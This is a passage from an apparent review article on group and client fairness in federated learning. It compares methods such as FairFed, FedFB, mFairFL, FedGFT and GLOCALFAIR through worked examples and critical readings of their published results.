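Here s_i is 0 or 1 depending on the person's group, s̄ is the average of s_i, and d(x_i) is the signed distance from the model's decision boundary. With equal record weights, the constraint limits the difference between the groups' average distances. This constraint is weaker than demographic parity. For example, if everyone in one group is at −0.1 and the other group is split evenly between −1.2 and +1.0, both averages are −0.1, but the model would approve nobody in the first group and half of the second.

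Each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the model, the numbers α_m and the current parity term to the clients.
2. Each client trains on its weighted loss plus a penalty based on the parity term.
3. It returns its parameters and a list of coefficients, which describe how its loss, total weight and parity term depend on each α_m.
4. The server takes a plain average of the parameters, adds up the coefficients and finds the α_m that raise the loss most.

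In the fourth step, the server must respect the parity constraint when it chooses the α_m, so the adversary can pick only weightings under which the current model already satisfies the constraint. Du and colleagues describe the result as a fairness guarantee on unknown data, but their equations do not require parity under every weighting. Experiments provide most of the support for that claim.

### What the constraint achieved

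In the main test on the Adult data, Du and colleagues trained on 80 per cent of the people in private firms and 20 per cent of everyone else, and tested on the rest. One client held the private employees and the other held everyone else. The researchers divided Dutch census data similarly, by whether people were married with children. The models were logistic regressions. The parity gap is the difference between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes.

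| Training | Adult, accuracy | Adult, parity gap | Dutch, accuracy | Dutch, parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary federated | 80.0% | 0.148 | 79.5% | 0.195 |
| Agnostic, client weights | 77.7% | 0.115 | 77.4% | 0.124 |
| Agnostic, record weights | 82.9% | 0.131 | 81.6% | 0.215 |
| Ordinary with parity constraint | 75.3% | 0.085 | 70.1% | 0.096 |
| Record weights in loss and constraint | 76.3% | 0.020 | 72.1% | 0.037 |

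Agnostic training with client weights narrowed the gap but left it at more than twice the 0.05 that Du and colleagues regard as fair. When they split the Adult data at random, so that both clients had the same mix of people, agnostic training with client weights barely changed the gap (0.148 compared with 0.149). Record weights alone gave the best accuracy but widened the gap on the Dutch data.

Using the weights in the constraint as well as the loss, rather than only in the loss, reduced the Adult gap from 0.067 to 0.020 overall and from 0.080 to 0.018 for people outside private firms. Compared with ordinary training, this full method lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on Adult and 7.5 on the Dutch data. Without a shift between training and test data, the ordinary parity constraint did about as well, so the added complexity seems worthwhile only if the model will serve a population different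 from the one it was trained on.

### Reweighing before training

A simpler approach weights the records once, before training starts. Abay and colleagues adapted an existing method called reweighing, which breaks the link between group and outcome in the training data. A record from group s with outcome y gets the weight

W(s, y) = (n_s · n_y) / (n · n_{s,y})

where n_s counts the group, n_y counts the outcome and n_{s,y} counts people with both. In the three-hospital example, 100 of 300 older patients and 200 of 700 younger ones need specialist care. An older patient in need gets a weight of 300 · 300 / (1,000 · 100) = 0.9, and a younger one gets 1.05. After weighting, 30 per cent of each group is in need. This pushes the model towards demographic parity, but if older patients really do need more care, the weights teach the model to understate it.

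In local reweighing, each client calculates the weights from its own records, without sending anything to the server. Abay and colleagues found that this worked well on the Adult and COMPAS data (COMPAS concerns whether defendants reoffend). It noticeably reduced bias even when only two of eight clients used it. It also worked when 99 per cent of a client's records came from one group, which left about 37 people from the other. If all of a client's records come from one group, every weight is 1 and the method has no effect.

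Global reweighing avoids this failure because the server calculates one set of weights from all clients' counts. Those counts must stay valid, so Abay and colleagues do not recommend the method where clients join or leave during training. Their third method, federated prejudice removal, adds a penalty to each client's loss when predictions depend on the sensitive attribute. It reduced bias less than local reweighing did, and stronger penalties sharply lowered the F1 score, a measure of how well the model identifies positive cases.

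### FairFed

Local corrections can add up badly when clients differ. Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, in *FairFed*, let each client correct its own training as it likes and change how the server averages the results. Let F be the gap in true positive rates across the whole federation and F_k the gap at client k. After each round, the weight of client k changes to

new weight = old weight − β · (Δ_k − average Δ), where Δ_k = |F − F_k|

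Clients whose local gap is close to the overall gap gain weight, on the theory that their local corrections suit the whole population. Suppose the overall gap is −0.10 and the three hospitals have gaps of −0.12, −0.06 and +0.05. Their distances from the overall gap, Δ_k, are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.15, which average 0.07. With β = 1, the hospitals' weights change from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) to (0.65, 0.33, 0.02).

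Hospital 3 has lost most of its influence because its patients are unusual, which is the opposite of what client fairness calls for. The same distances in the next round would make its weight negative, since the published formula has no lower limit. A client where the model is already fair can also lose weight because the model is unfair elsewhere.

The table shows gaps in true positive rates between women and men on Adult, and between non-white and white defendants on COMPAS. The clients differed strongly in their mix of groups.

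| Method | Adult, accuracy | Adult, gap | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83.5% | −0.174 | 67.4% | −0.065 |
| Best local correction | 83.1% | 0.052 | 66.6% | −0.055 |
| Global reweighing | 83.4% | −0.030 | 67.3% | −0.060 |
| FedFB | 82.5% | −0.019 | 67.4% | −0.062 |
| FairFed with local reweighing | 83.0% | −0.017 | 67.2% | −0.057 |

FairFed narrowly did best on Adult, and no method in the table helped much on COMPAS. When FairFed was combined with a different local correction, it reduced the COMPAS gap to 0.037, but accuracy fell by 1.3 points.

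Ezzeldin and colleagues also tested natural divisions of data, which are rare in this literature. They used 1.66 million census records, treating the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as clients. The gap between white and non-white people was −0.062 under FedAvg, −0.066 with local reweighing and −0.050 with FairFed, and accuracy hardly changed. In a study of stress among nursing staff at a Los Angeles hospital, FairFed almost eliminated a gap of −0.199 between women and men. But its accuracy was 55.6 per cent, compared with about 53 per cent for predicting "not stressed" for everyone.

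### FedFB

FedFB, by Zeng and colleagues, reweights groups instead of clients during training. Within each group, it shifts weight between people with positive and negative outcomes. If group A receives more favourable predictions than group B, the server gives more weight to members of A with negative outcomes and members of B with positive ones.

For Model X in the loan example, the approval rates of groups A and B differ by 0.4. The two outcomes in each group start with weights of 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on would-be defaulters in group A rises to 0.57 and the weight on those who would repay falls to 0.43. The weights in group B move in the opposite direction. FedMinMax would not change the groups' weights, because their errors are already equal.

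Zeng and colleagues also prove that combining locally fair models does not always produce a fair model, because a model that is fair on its own client's data can be unfair on other clients' data. In one of their examples, two clients have the same proportions of both groups but very different spreads in the feature used for prediction. However strictly each client enforces parity on its own data, the averaged predictions have a parity gap of at least about 0.21.

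Their tests on real data support FedFB less clearly. In these tests, the parity gap is the largest difference between a group's rate and the overall rate.

| Training | Adult, accuracy | Adult, gap | COMPAS, accuracy | COMPAS, gap | Bank, accuracy | Bank, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 82.9% | 0.153 | 65.5% | 0.167 | 89.8% | 0.026 |
| Locally fair models, combined once | 82.5% | 0.034 | 62.0% | 0.088 | 89.2% | 0.014 |
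| Local fair training with FedAvg | 80.1% | 0.123 | 59.5% | 0.059 | 89.3% | 0.017 |
| FedFB | 80.4% | 0.028 | 60.6% | 0.086 | 88.3% | 0.000 |
| Fair training on pooled data | 81.4% | 0.010 | 61.6% | 0.036 | 88.3% | 0.000 |

On Adult and COMPAS, combining locally fair models just once gave almost the same gap as FedFB, with better accuracy. The perfect result on the Bank data is suspect. The task is to predict which customers will take out a deposit, and about 88.3 per cent of them did not. A model that predicted "no" for everyone would have the same accuracy as FedFB and no gap.

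Zeng and colleagues also adapted FedFB to client parity and found it competitive with methods designed for that aim. But they divided the clients by sensitive attribute in that test, so fairness between clients was largely the same as fairness between groups. The test therefore cannot show whether the two kinds of fairness conflict when groups are spread over many clients.

### Scoring each kind of method on the other goal

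*Multi-dimensional Fair Federated Learning* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces mFairFL, which aims for both group fairness and fairness across clients. It adds the gaps between groups to the training loss and raises their weight while they exceed a tolerance. The server also checks for clients whose gradients conflict before averaging.

Suppose two clients have gradients (2, 0) and (−1, 1). A step against the first gradient would raise the second client's loss. Adding the second gradient to the first gives (1, 1), which is perpendicular to (−1, 1), so a small step against it leaves the second client's loss roughly unchanged. mFairFL makes such corrections in order of increasing client loss, so the worst-served clients come last and get the most protection.

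Su and colleagues divided each data set among five clients with very different mixes of sensitive groups. They scored client-fair and group-fair methods on both kinds of fairness. FPFL, another method, adds group fairness as a constraint. The client gap measures how unequal accuracy is across clients, and lower is better for both gaps.

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Adult: parity gap | Adult: client gap | COMPAS: accuracy | COMPAS: parity gap | COMPAS: client gap | Bank: accuracy | Bank: parity gap | Bank: client gap |
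|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 79.2% | not given | 0.219 | 59.4% | not given | 0.179 | 84.2% | not given | 0.147 |
| FedMGDA+ (client-fair) | 83.7% | 0.238 | 0.063 | 63.5% | 0.136 | 0.044 | 87.4% | 0.084 | 0.065 |
| FairFed (group-fair) | 75.6% | 0.009 | 0.244 | 55.1% | 0.009 | 0.186 | 82.4% | 0.003 | 0.164 |
| FPFL (group-fair) | 75.4% | 0.023 | 0.228 | 55.3% | 0.033 | 0.157 | 82.2% | 0.008 | 0.153 |
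| FedFB (group-fair) | 77.9% | 0.014 | 0.058 | 55.7% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 83.7% | 0.014 | 0.067 |
| mFairFL (both) | 79.2% | 0.012 | 0.036 | 59.6% | 0.005 | 0.022 | 84.4% | 0.005 | 0.028 |

These results are direct evidence that achieving one kind of fairness does not ensure the other. FedMGDA+ made accuracy much more even across clients but left large gaps between groups. FairFed nearly closed the group gaps, but its client gap was larger than FedAvg's on all three data sets, as one might expect because it gives unusual clients less weight. The table does not show whether FedMGDA+ made the group gaps worse, because Su and colleagues give no group results for FedAvg.

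The two goals also don't seem fundamentally opposed, since FedFB and mFairFL scored well on both. However, mFairFL was 3.0 to 4.5 points less accurate than FedMGDA+, and the difference grew to 5.8 points when Su and colleagues protected both sex and age on Adult.

These losses in accuracy are uncertain. A second table in the same paper lists mFairFL's accuracy on Adult as 85.3 per cent instead of 79.2, which would make it more accurate than FedMGDA+, and the paper does not explain the difference. The comparison methods may also have had too little training, since every federated method ran for only ten rounds. FairFed reached only 75.6 per cent on Adult here, compared with 83.0 per cent in Ezzeldin and colleagues' own tests, which divided the data differently.

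About 76 per cent of people in the Adult data earn $50,000 or less, so predicting a low income for everyone would at least match that last accuracy figure and would satisfy demographic parity and equalized odds exactly. Always predicting the most common outcome would be about 55 per cent accurate on COMPAS and 88 per cent on Bank. Compared with this baseline, FairFed and FPFL achieved almost nothing on COMPAS, and no method in the table was useful on Bank if accuracy is the measure.

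### Methods from 2025

In *AFed*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) try to improve local corrections by giving each client information about the people in other clients' data. The clients jointly train a generator, a network that produces artificial examples for a chosen sensitive group. These examples are compact internal representations, not readable records.

Each client takes the representation of a real person, generates one for the other group and blends the two in varying proportions. It then penalises the model if its prediction changes with the blend. A hospital with almost no older patients can thus train on artificial representations of them. In tests with five clients, the stronger version of AFed gave a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity than FairFed on three sets of face images. It also beat a fair model trained on the pooled data, which suggests that the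 artificial examples did more than compensate for the data being split between clients and improved training in general.

Clients can minimise a federation's loss separately because it is a weighted sum of their own losses. Rychener, Kuhn and Hu (2025) prove in *Global Group Fairness in Federated Learning via Function Tracking* that a penalty for differences between the groups' overall predictions cannot in general be split into such a sum. In the earlier income example, the 20-point gaps among private employees and among everyone else cancelled out, so the overall penalty would be zero although both local penalties would be positive.

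Their solution gives every client the same temporary estimate of how predictions are distributed across the whole federation. In each round, the clients share a sample of the model's predictions for each group and use these samples to construct a function that is high where the first group's predictions are more common and low where the second group's are. Each client then adjusts its model to lower this function for its members of the first group and raise it for its members of the second. If older patients mostly have scores near 0.2 and younger ones near 0.6, this pushes older patients' scores up and younger patients' scores down.

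The function is exact on average at the start of a round and becomes less accurate as the clients train. It compares whole distributions, so it would detect the difference that Du and colleagues' constraint can miss because it uses average distances.

### What clients have to disclose

Most of these methods require clients to share some information about their groups, but none requires the server to know any individual's sex or race.

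| Method | Information shared besides the model | Are totals over clients enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Local reweighing | None | Not applicable |
| Global reweighing | Number of people by group and outcome, once | Yes |
| FairFed | The same counts for positive outcomes, then accuracy and fairness measures each round | Yes |
| FedFB | A fairness measure for each group, repeatedly | Yes |
| Du and colleagues' method | Coefficients for every kernel, each round | Yes |
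| Function tracking | Samples of predictions for each group, each round | No |
| mFairFL | Each client's loss and gradients, by group, each round | No |

When the server needs only totals, clients can use secure aggregation. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one adds to its report and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel in the sum, so the server learns only the total.

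FairFed shows how a server can calculate the gap in true positive rates between two groups from the sum of the hospitals' reports. In the three-hospital example, Model 1 finds 50 of the 100 older patients in need and 160 of the 200 younger ones. At Hospital 1, it finds 22 older and 110 younger patients, so the hospital reports 22/100 − 110/200 = −0.33. The other two report −0.02 and +0.05. The server sees only the sum, −0.30, which is the difference between the true positive rates of 50 and 80 per cent.

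Secure aggregation still reveals the total, so in a federation of two hospitals, either one could subtract its own report and learn the other's. It is also incompatible with mFairFL as designed, because mFairFL's server has to compare individual clients' gradients. Du and colleagues chose the centres of their 200 kernels from the training data, and every client needs those centres to calculate its weights. A real federation would have to find artificial centres or share 200 people's records with every client.

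Differential privacy protects totals by adding random noise. It guarantees that including or removing one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. Abay and colleagues tested differential privacy with global reweighing, using eight parties and the Adult dataset. The table shows the gap in true positive rates between women and men and its variation over three runs.

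| ε | Gap |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| 1.0 | −0.02 ± 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.00 ± 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.14 ± 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 ± 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 ± 0.17 |

They conclude that the method works for ε as low as 0.4, but the result at 0.4 was one of the worst. The noise may not be the cause, because with the usual kind of noise for counts, ε = 0.4 would typically change each count by only three or four people, and each party has 4,884 records. Three runs are too few to tell. The noise would affect small clinics more, since a change of four people matters if only ten older patients needed care.

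These methods work only if the clients know who belongs to which group. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation treats sex and age as ordinary personal data but prohibits processing data on race, religion or health unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk AI systems to process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties and delete them once the bias has been corrected.

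Methods in which clients share only totals are well suited to the ban on passing the data to others. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that use AI systems as well as those that provide them. Federations should therefore check the wording now in force.

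## Group fairness across the federation and at each client

A model can treat two groups equally across a federation and unequally at every client. Suppose two hospitals have equally many patients, half from group A and half from group B, and a model makes these errors:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| Hospital 2 | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Both hospitals | 10% | 10% | 10% |

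Both hospitals have an error of 10 per cent, so client parity holds. The two groups also have equal errors across the federation. But within each hospital, the groups' errors differ by 10 points, and these gaps cancel out only because they run in opposite directions. FedMinMax adjusts the groups' weights using their overall losses, so it would keep the weights equal here.

Global group fairness compares how a model treats groups across all clients' data, while local group fairness compares them within each client's data. Meerza and colleagues consider local fairness more important when hospitals with different patients share a model for detecting brain tumours, because each hospital will use the model on its own patients. Patients whose group is treated worse at one hospital don't benefit if the model favours that group at another. A bank with many branches, however, may have to answer for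 how it treats its customers as a whole.

### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, separate disparity that appears at both levels from disparity that appears at only one. They use mutual information, written I, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another:

global disparity = I(A; Ŷ)

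local disparity = I(A; Ŷ | S)

Global disparity is how much a person's prediction Ŷ reveals about their group A. Local disparity is how much it reveals to someone who already knows the person's client S. Each is zero exactly when demographic parity holds at that level. Hamman and Dutta then split both quantities into parts that cannot be negative:

global disparity = unique + redundant

local disparity = unique + masked

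They illustrate each part with two banks that share a loan model. The banks have equally many customers, half of them women overall.

| Disparity | Customers | Who gets a loan | Global | Local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Half women at each bank | Men at both banks | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Redundant | 90% women at Bank 1, 90% men at Bank 2 | Everyone at Bank 2, nobody at Bank 1 | 0.53 bits | 0 |
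| Masked | Half women at each bank | Men at Bank 1, women at Bank 2 | 0 | 1 bit |

Unique disparity contributes to unfairness both across the federation and at each client. With redundant disparity, each bank treats its male and female customers alike, but 90 per cent of all men get a loan and only 10 per cent of all women do. With masked disparity, opposite biases at different clients cancel out across the federation, as in the hospital example. A serious gap can look small when measured in bits. The 10-point error gaps at the two hospitals amount to a local disparity of only 0.02 bits.

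Hamman and Dutta define the unique part as the smallest local disparity compatible with two tables, one of groups by prediction and one of groups by client, so it does not depend on how the model treats the groups at each client. In one of their tests on the Adult data, the global disparity was 0.034 bits and the local disparity was 0.026 bits, but the unique part was zero. A masked part above zero does not prove that the clients have opposite biases.

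### When both levels can be fair

Perfect fairness at both levels requires all three parts to be zero. Hamman and Dutta prove that removing local disparity also removes global disparity if and only if no redundant disparity remains. Redundant disparity is always zero when every client has the same mix of groups. If masked disparity is zero, local disparity cannot exceed global disparity.

A short calculation shows what happens when the mix differs. Suppose each bank k approves men and women at the same rate v_k, so that local parity holds. Let m_k be the share of all men in the federation who use bank k, and f_k the share of all women. The overall gap in approval rates is

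Σ_k (m_k − f_k) · v_k

In the redundant example, this is (0.1 − 0.9) · 0 + (0.9 − 0.1) · 1 = 0.8. With two banks, the gap disappears only if both approve the same proportion of applicants, even if one bank's customers default far more often. With three or more banks, the approval rates can differ as long as the terms cancel.

Requiring parity at both levels can greatly reduce accuracy. Hamman and Dutta calculate the highest accuracy possible for a given limit on each disparity. In an artificial data set where people's group matched their client 90 per cent of the time, no model with perfect parity at both levels could be more than 64 per cent accurate.

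### Why locally fair training can fail

Local reweighing and similar methods correct each client's training in the hope that the averaged model will be fair. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, call this locally fair training. They prove that a model with no gap at any client can have a global gap of any size, and that a model with no global gap can have a gap of any size at every client. Their example is a college with two departments:

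| | Women applying | Women admitted | Men applying | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1 | 90 | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Department 2 | 10 | 8 | 90 | 72 |
| Both | 100 | 26 | 100 | 74 |

Department 1 admits 20 per cent of applicants of either sex and Department 2 admits 80 per cent, but the college admits 26 per cent of women and 74 per cent of men. Whether that is unfair depends on why the departments differ. If Department 2 simply has more places, its staff have treated applicants alike, and closing the gap through admissions alone would mean favouring women within departments. If the college gives fewer places to the subjects women choose, the departmental figures don't show the unfairness.

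Wang and colleagues also show that locally fair training limits the global gap when clients have similar group ratios. If no client has a gap above α, the global gap is at most α + β, where β measures how far the ratio of the two groups at any client departs from the overall ratio. For groups of equal size overall, keeping β at 0.05 requires each group to make up between about 49 and 51 per cent of every client. In the college example β is 8, so the bound is uninformative, because a gap cannot exceed 1. The earlier formula gives a tighter bound, with half the sum of |m_k − f_k| in place of β. For the three hospitals used throughout, with younger and older patients in place of men and women, this half-sum is 0.29, so perfect parity at every hospital could still leave a global gap of 29 percentage points.

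Hamman and Dutta tested the same approach on the Adult data with two clients, each of which added a penalty for local disparity to its training. The figures are in bits.

| How the data differ between clients | Local, before | Local, after | Global, before | Global, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix of men and women | 0.036 | 0.006 | 0.036 | 0.006 |
| Mostly women at one, mostly men at the other | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.043 | 0.063 |
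| Opposite links between sex and income | 0.176 | 0.094 | 0.032 | 0.042 |

The penalty reduced both global and local disparity only when the clients had the same mix. Hamman and Dutta say it made disparities worse in the other two cases, but in one of them, where the clients had opposite links between sex and income, it raised the global disparity and almost halved the local one.

FedGFT, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, reduces the global gap directly. It uses the fact that this gap is a weighted average of one term per client:

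F_k = a_k / b − c_k / d

Here a_k is the share of client k's people who are women with a favourable prediction, c_k is the corresponding share for men, and b and d are the shares of women and men in the whole federation. For the college, F_1 = 0.18/0.5 − 0.02/0.5 = 0.32 and F_2 = 0.08/0.5 − 0.72/0.5 = −1.28. Their average is −0.48, the college-wide gap. In each round, the server calculates this gap and sends every client a multiplier that reflects the gap's sign and size. Each client adds F_k times the multiplier to its training loss. Both departments would then raise women's scores and lower men's, although neither had a gap of its own.

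FedGFT can therefore create local gaps to close a global one, but Wang and colleagues report only global gaps. Their main tests used ten clients and 20 runs. The table shows the demographic parity gap in percentage points, by race for the Adult data and by sex for recognising smiles in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs.

| Clients' data | Method | Adult, accuracy | Adult, gap | CelebA, accuracy | CelebA, gap |
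|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very different | FedAvg | 79.8% | 2.9 | 91.4% | 14.7 |
| | Local reweighing | 79.2% | 2.0 | 91.9% | 13.7 |
| | FairFed | 67.9% | 1.6 | 91.7% | 13.8 |
| | FedGFT | 80.0% | 0.8 | 88.9% | 8.1 |
| Nearly alike | FedAvg | 81.4% | 4.7 | 92.0% | 13.6 |
| | Local reweighing | 81.1% | 2.9 | 91.9% | 13.8 |
| | FairFed | 81.6% | 2.8 | 91.4% | 13.7 |
| | FedGFT | 81.0% | 0.6 | 90.8% | 6.4 |

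FedGFT had the smallest gap in every case, and it lost little accuracy on Adult and 1 to 3 points on CelebA. But these results do not confirm the theory behind FedGFT, because local reweighing still had a larger gap when the clients were nearly alike. It should have caught up there if differences between clients were its main weakness. Reweighing may be a weak way to reduce this particular gap. When Wang and colleagues compared true positive rates on CelebA instead, local reweighing did about as well as FedGFT.

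### How bias spreads between clients

Joining a federation can also widen a client's own gap. Chang and Shokri (2023), in *Bias Propagation in Federated Learning*, treated the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as 51 parties. Each had 1,000 training records and took part in every round, so FedAvg gave them equal weight and the federation satisfied contribution fairness exactly. Chang and Shokri compared the federated model with models each party trained alone and with one trained on the pooled data. The table gives the equalized-odds gap averaged over the parties. This gap is the largest difference between groups in true or false positive rates.

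| Task and groups | Alone | Pooled | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, by race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Public health insurance, by sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Public health insurance, by race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
| Employment, by sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, by race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |

On the income task, federation raised average accuracy from 73.8 to 78.5 per cent, and almost every party gained. But the gap between men and women grew by about a third. On the health insurance and employment tasks, federation improved accuracy and narrowed the gaps.

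Chang and Shokri conclude that federated training adds bias beyond what pooled training would produce. The income task and a test on photographs support this, but the other two tasks do not, since federation narrowed their gaps about as much as pooling did. Even for income by sex, the difference between pooled and federated training (0.021) is smaller than the standard deviation of the pooled result (0.030). There is stronger evidence that federation can leave parties with larger gaps than they would have if they trained alone.

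Parties with large gaps when training alone tended to benefit from federation, and those with small gaps tended to lose. Chang and Shokri report strong correlations between a party's initial gap and the reduction it got from federation. Some correlation would arise by chance, because the reduction is calculated from the initial gap. A party whose own model happened to be unusually biased would probably seem to benefit from any replacement.

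Their other test avoids this problem. In each round, they recalculated the average without one party's update and checked how the gaps at all parties changed. Leaving out a strongly biased party tended to narrow the gaps, and the total harm from such parties grew throughout training. Equal weights do not prevent this harm, since they give a biased party as much influence as any other. Reducing that party's weight might help the other parties' patients or customers, but it would violate contribution fairness.

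Chang and Shokri traced the bias to a small part of the model. Sex was one of the inputs, and 104 of 1,792 parameters acted on it directly. Local training at the most biased party increased the size of these parameters, and averaging passed the increase on to everyone. Changing only these 104 parameters in the finished model had a large effect:

| Parameters attached to sex | Equalized-odds gap | Demographic parity gap | Accuracy |
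|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.067 | 77.9% |
| Unchanged | 0.198 | 0.217 | 78.5% |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 67% |

Multiplying them by 0.1 is close to removing sex from the inputs, which the federation could have done before training. The finding is less useful when other features reveal a person's sex, because the bias may then be spread over many parameters. Chang and Shokri leave that case to future work.

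### GLOCALFAIR

GLOCALFAIR, by Meerza and colleagues, also checks the parameters for signs of bias and is designed to improve fairness at both levels. Each client limits how far any group's false positive and false negative rates may differ from the client's overall rates. In the main experiments, these limits were between 0.06 and 0.10. If the model exceeds a limit, the client increases a penalty in its training loss.

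The server receives no information about sensitive groups. Instead, it calculates the Gini coefficient of each client's parameters. Economists use this number to measure income inequality. Here it is 0 if all parameters have the same size, and close to 1 if a few dominate. The server groups clients with similar coefficients into clusters, averages the updates within each cluster by data size, and multiplies each cluster's average by

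e^(−γ · G)

where G is the cluster's mean coefficient and γ is 0.6 in the experiments. A cluster with G = 0.3 gets a factor of 0.84, and one with G = 0.7 gets 0.66.

Meerza and colleagues argue that, under their local limits, biased updates have more uneven parameters, and they illustrate this with four clients. But parameters can be uneven for other reasons. A clinic treating a rare disease with one telltale symptom might need a few large parameters, which would reduce its influence. In the published formula, a cluster's weight also does not depend on its size, so one unusual client could count as much as dozens of similar ones.

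The table shows the equalized-odds gap between men and women. The client spread is the highest client accuracy minus the lowest, in percentage points.

| Data | Method | Global gap | Average local gap | Client spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | FedAvg | 0.45 | 0.43 | 13.5 | 83.0% |
| | q-FFL | 0.36 | 0.40 | 8.3 | 79.3% |
| | FairFed | 0.16 | 0.33 | 9.8 | 78.6% |
| | FedFB | 0.21 | 0.29 | 9.8 | 79.1% |
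| | GLOCALFAIR | 0.09 | 0.17 | 9.5 | 79.2% |
| Adult | FedAvg | 0.30 | 0.21 | 34.6 | 83.8% |
| | q-FFL | 0.28 | 0.18 | 28.0 | 81.5% |
| | FairFed | 0.12 | 0.15 | 25.0 | 77.5% |
| | FedFB | 0.10 | 0.14 | 27.3 | 79.0% |
| | GLOCALFAIR | 0.08 | 0.11 | 17.3 | 81.2% |

On CelebA, FairFed cut the global gap by almost two thirds but the average local gap by less than a quarter. Some of the remaining local gap may be noise, because a gap measured on few people is rarely zero even for a fair model. GLOCALFAIR had the smallest gaps at both levels, but its accuracy was 3.8 points lower than FedAvg's on CelebA and 2.6 points lower on Adult. q-FFL had the smallest spread across clients in the CelebA rows and the largest gaps after FedAvg. It is unclear what the gap measures, because the printed formula leaves out the true outcome and so describes demographic parity instead.

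### The accuracy cost of meeting both levels

Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, measured the cost more directly by enforcing each level separately and then both together. Their method adjusts an ordinary FedAvg model after training:

1. Each client reports how its predictions compare with the true outcomes for each group.
2. The server finds the true positive rates that give the highest accuracy while keeping the global and local gaps below chosen limits.
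3. Each client reaches those rates by keeping the model's prediction for some people in each group and giving the others a fixed answer, chosen at random.

The experiments covered income prediction with two clients, public insurance coverage with the 50 US states as clients, and diagnosis from 10,000 skin images with five clients divided by age. The sensitive attribute was race for insurance and sex for the other two. Each task used a different fairness measure, so the gaps are comparable only within a task.

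| Task | Fairness enforced | Average local gap | Global gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | None | 0.287 | 0.226 | 84.5% |
| | Global only | 0.155 | 0.003 | 81.0% |
| | Local only | 0.044 | 0.023 | 81.0% |
| | Both | 0.039 | 0.003 | 81.0% |
| Insurance | None | 0.103 | 0.062 | 77.8% |
| | Global only | 0.163 | 0.001 | 76.6% |
| | Local only | 0.048 | 0.020 | 76.5% |
| | Both | 0.041 | 0.001 | 76.4% |
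| Skin images | None | 0.421 | 0.198 | 75.4% |
| | Global only | 0.241 | 0.048 | 74.9% |
| | Local only | 0.116 | 0.161 | 69.5% |
| | Both | 0.113 | 0.056 | 69.4% |

Enforcing fairness at both levels lowered accuracy by 3.5 points for income, 1.4 for insurance and 6.0 for skin images. For income, global fairness alone lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and adding local fairness lowered it no further. For skin images, almost all of the loss came from local fairness. The insurance results show that enforcing global fairness can make local fairness worse, since the average local gap rose from 0.103 to 0.163.

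How much accuracy is lost depends on how the groups are spread over clients. Duan and colleagues redistributed the skin images and lowered the limits on both the global and local gaps from 0.3 to 0.05. Accuracy fell by 5.5 per cent of its starting value when women made up 40 per cent of every client, and by 8.1 per cent when their share ranged from 10 to 90 per cent. Once the local gaps were below 0.05, lowering the global limit did not reduce accuracy when the shares were equal, but reduced it by 2.5 per cent when they differed most. This fits Hamman and Dutta's result that local fairness brings global fairness when every client has the same mix of groups.

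A better method might lose less accuracy than these figures show, because Duan and colleagues simplified the calculation by considering only some of the achievable true positive rates. A practical objection to their method is that some patients would receive a diagnosis that ignored their skin image. A clinic is unlikely to accept such random adjustments when it diagnoses cancer, though it might when it allocates appointments.

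Averaging local gaps across clients can hide a large gap at one of them. *FedFACT* (2025) instead evaluates methods by the largest gap at any client. Measuring this reliably requires enough people at each client, so the experiments use only two clients for COMPAS and five for the other data sets.

### Clients with different biases

Most of these experiments assume that every client has the same kind of bias. They also use artificial clients. Fewer than 10 per cent of the papers that Taik and colleagues reviewed tested fairness methods on data specific to the intended application.

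*FeDa4Fair* (Heilmann, Corbucci and colleagues, 2026) addresses the first problem with software and twelve data sets for testing methods on clients whose biases differ. With "attribute-bias", clients disadvantage people by different attributes, such as sex at one hospital and race at another. With "value-bias", the attribute is the same but the disadvantaged group differs, such as African-American patients at one hospital and Asian patients at another. The software can create or strengthen these patterns by deleting records or changing their labels.

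In the main attribute-bias test, the 50 states and Puerto Rico were clients that predicted income. Models trained locally had a larger parity gap by sex in 22 of them and by race in 29. Heilmann and colleagues compared these local models with three federated ones:

| Federated training | Gap by sex, compared with local models | Gap by race, compared with local models |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Larger for most clients | Larger for most clients |
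| PUFFLE, with a penalty for the gap by sex | Smaller for all clients | Larger for most clients |
| Local reweighing by sex | Smaller for all clients | Larger for most clients |

Only a few clients, including Alaska and Vermont, improved on both attributes with PUFFLE or reweighing. Clients whose main disparity was racial therefore had less to gain from joining. Although both methods targeted sex disparities, they still left smaller racial gaps than ordinary federated training with FedAvg.

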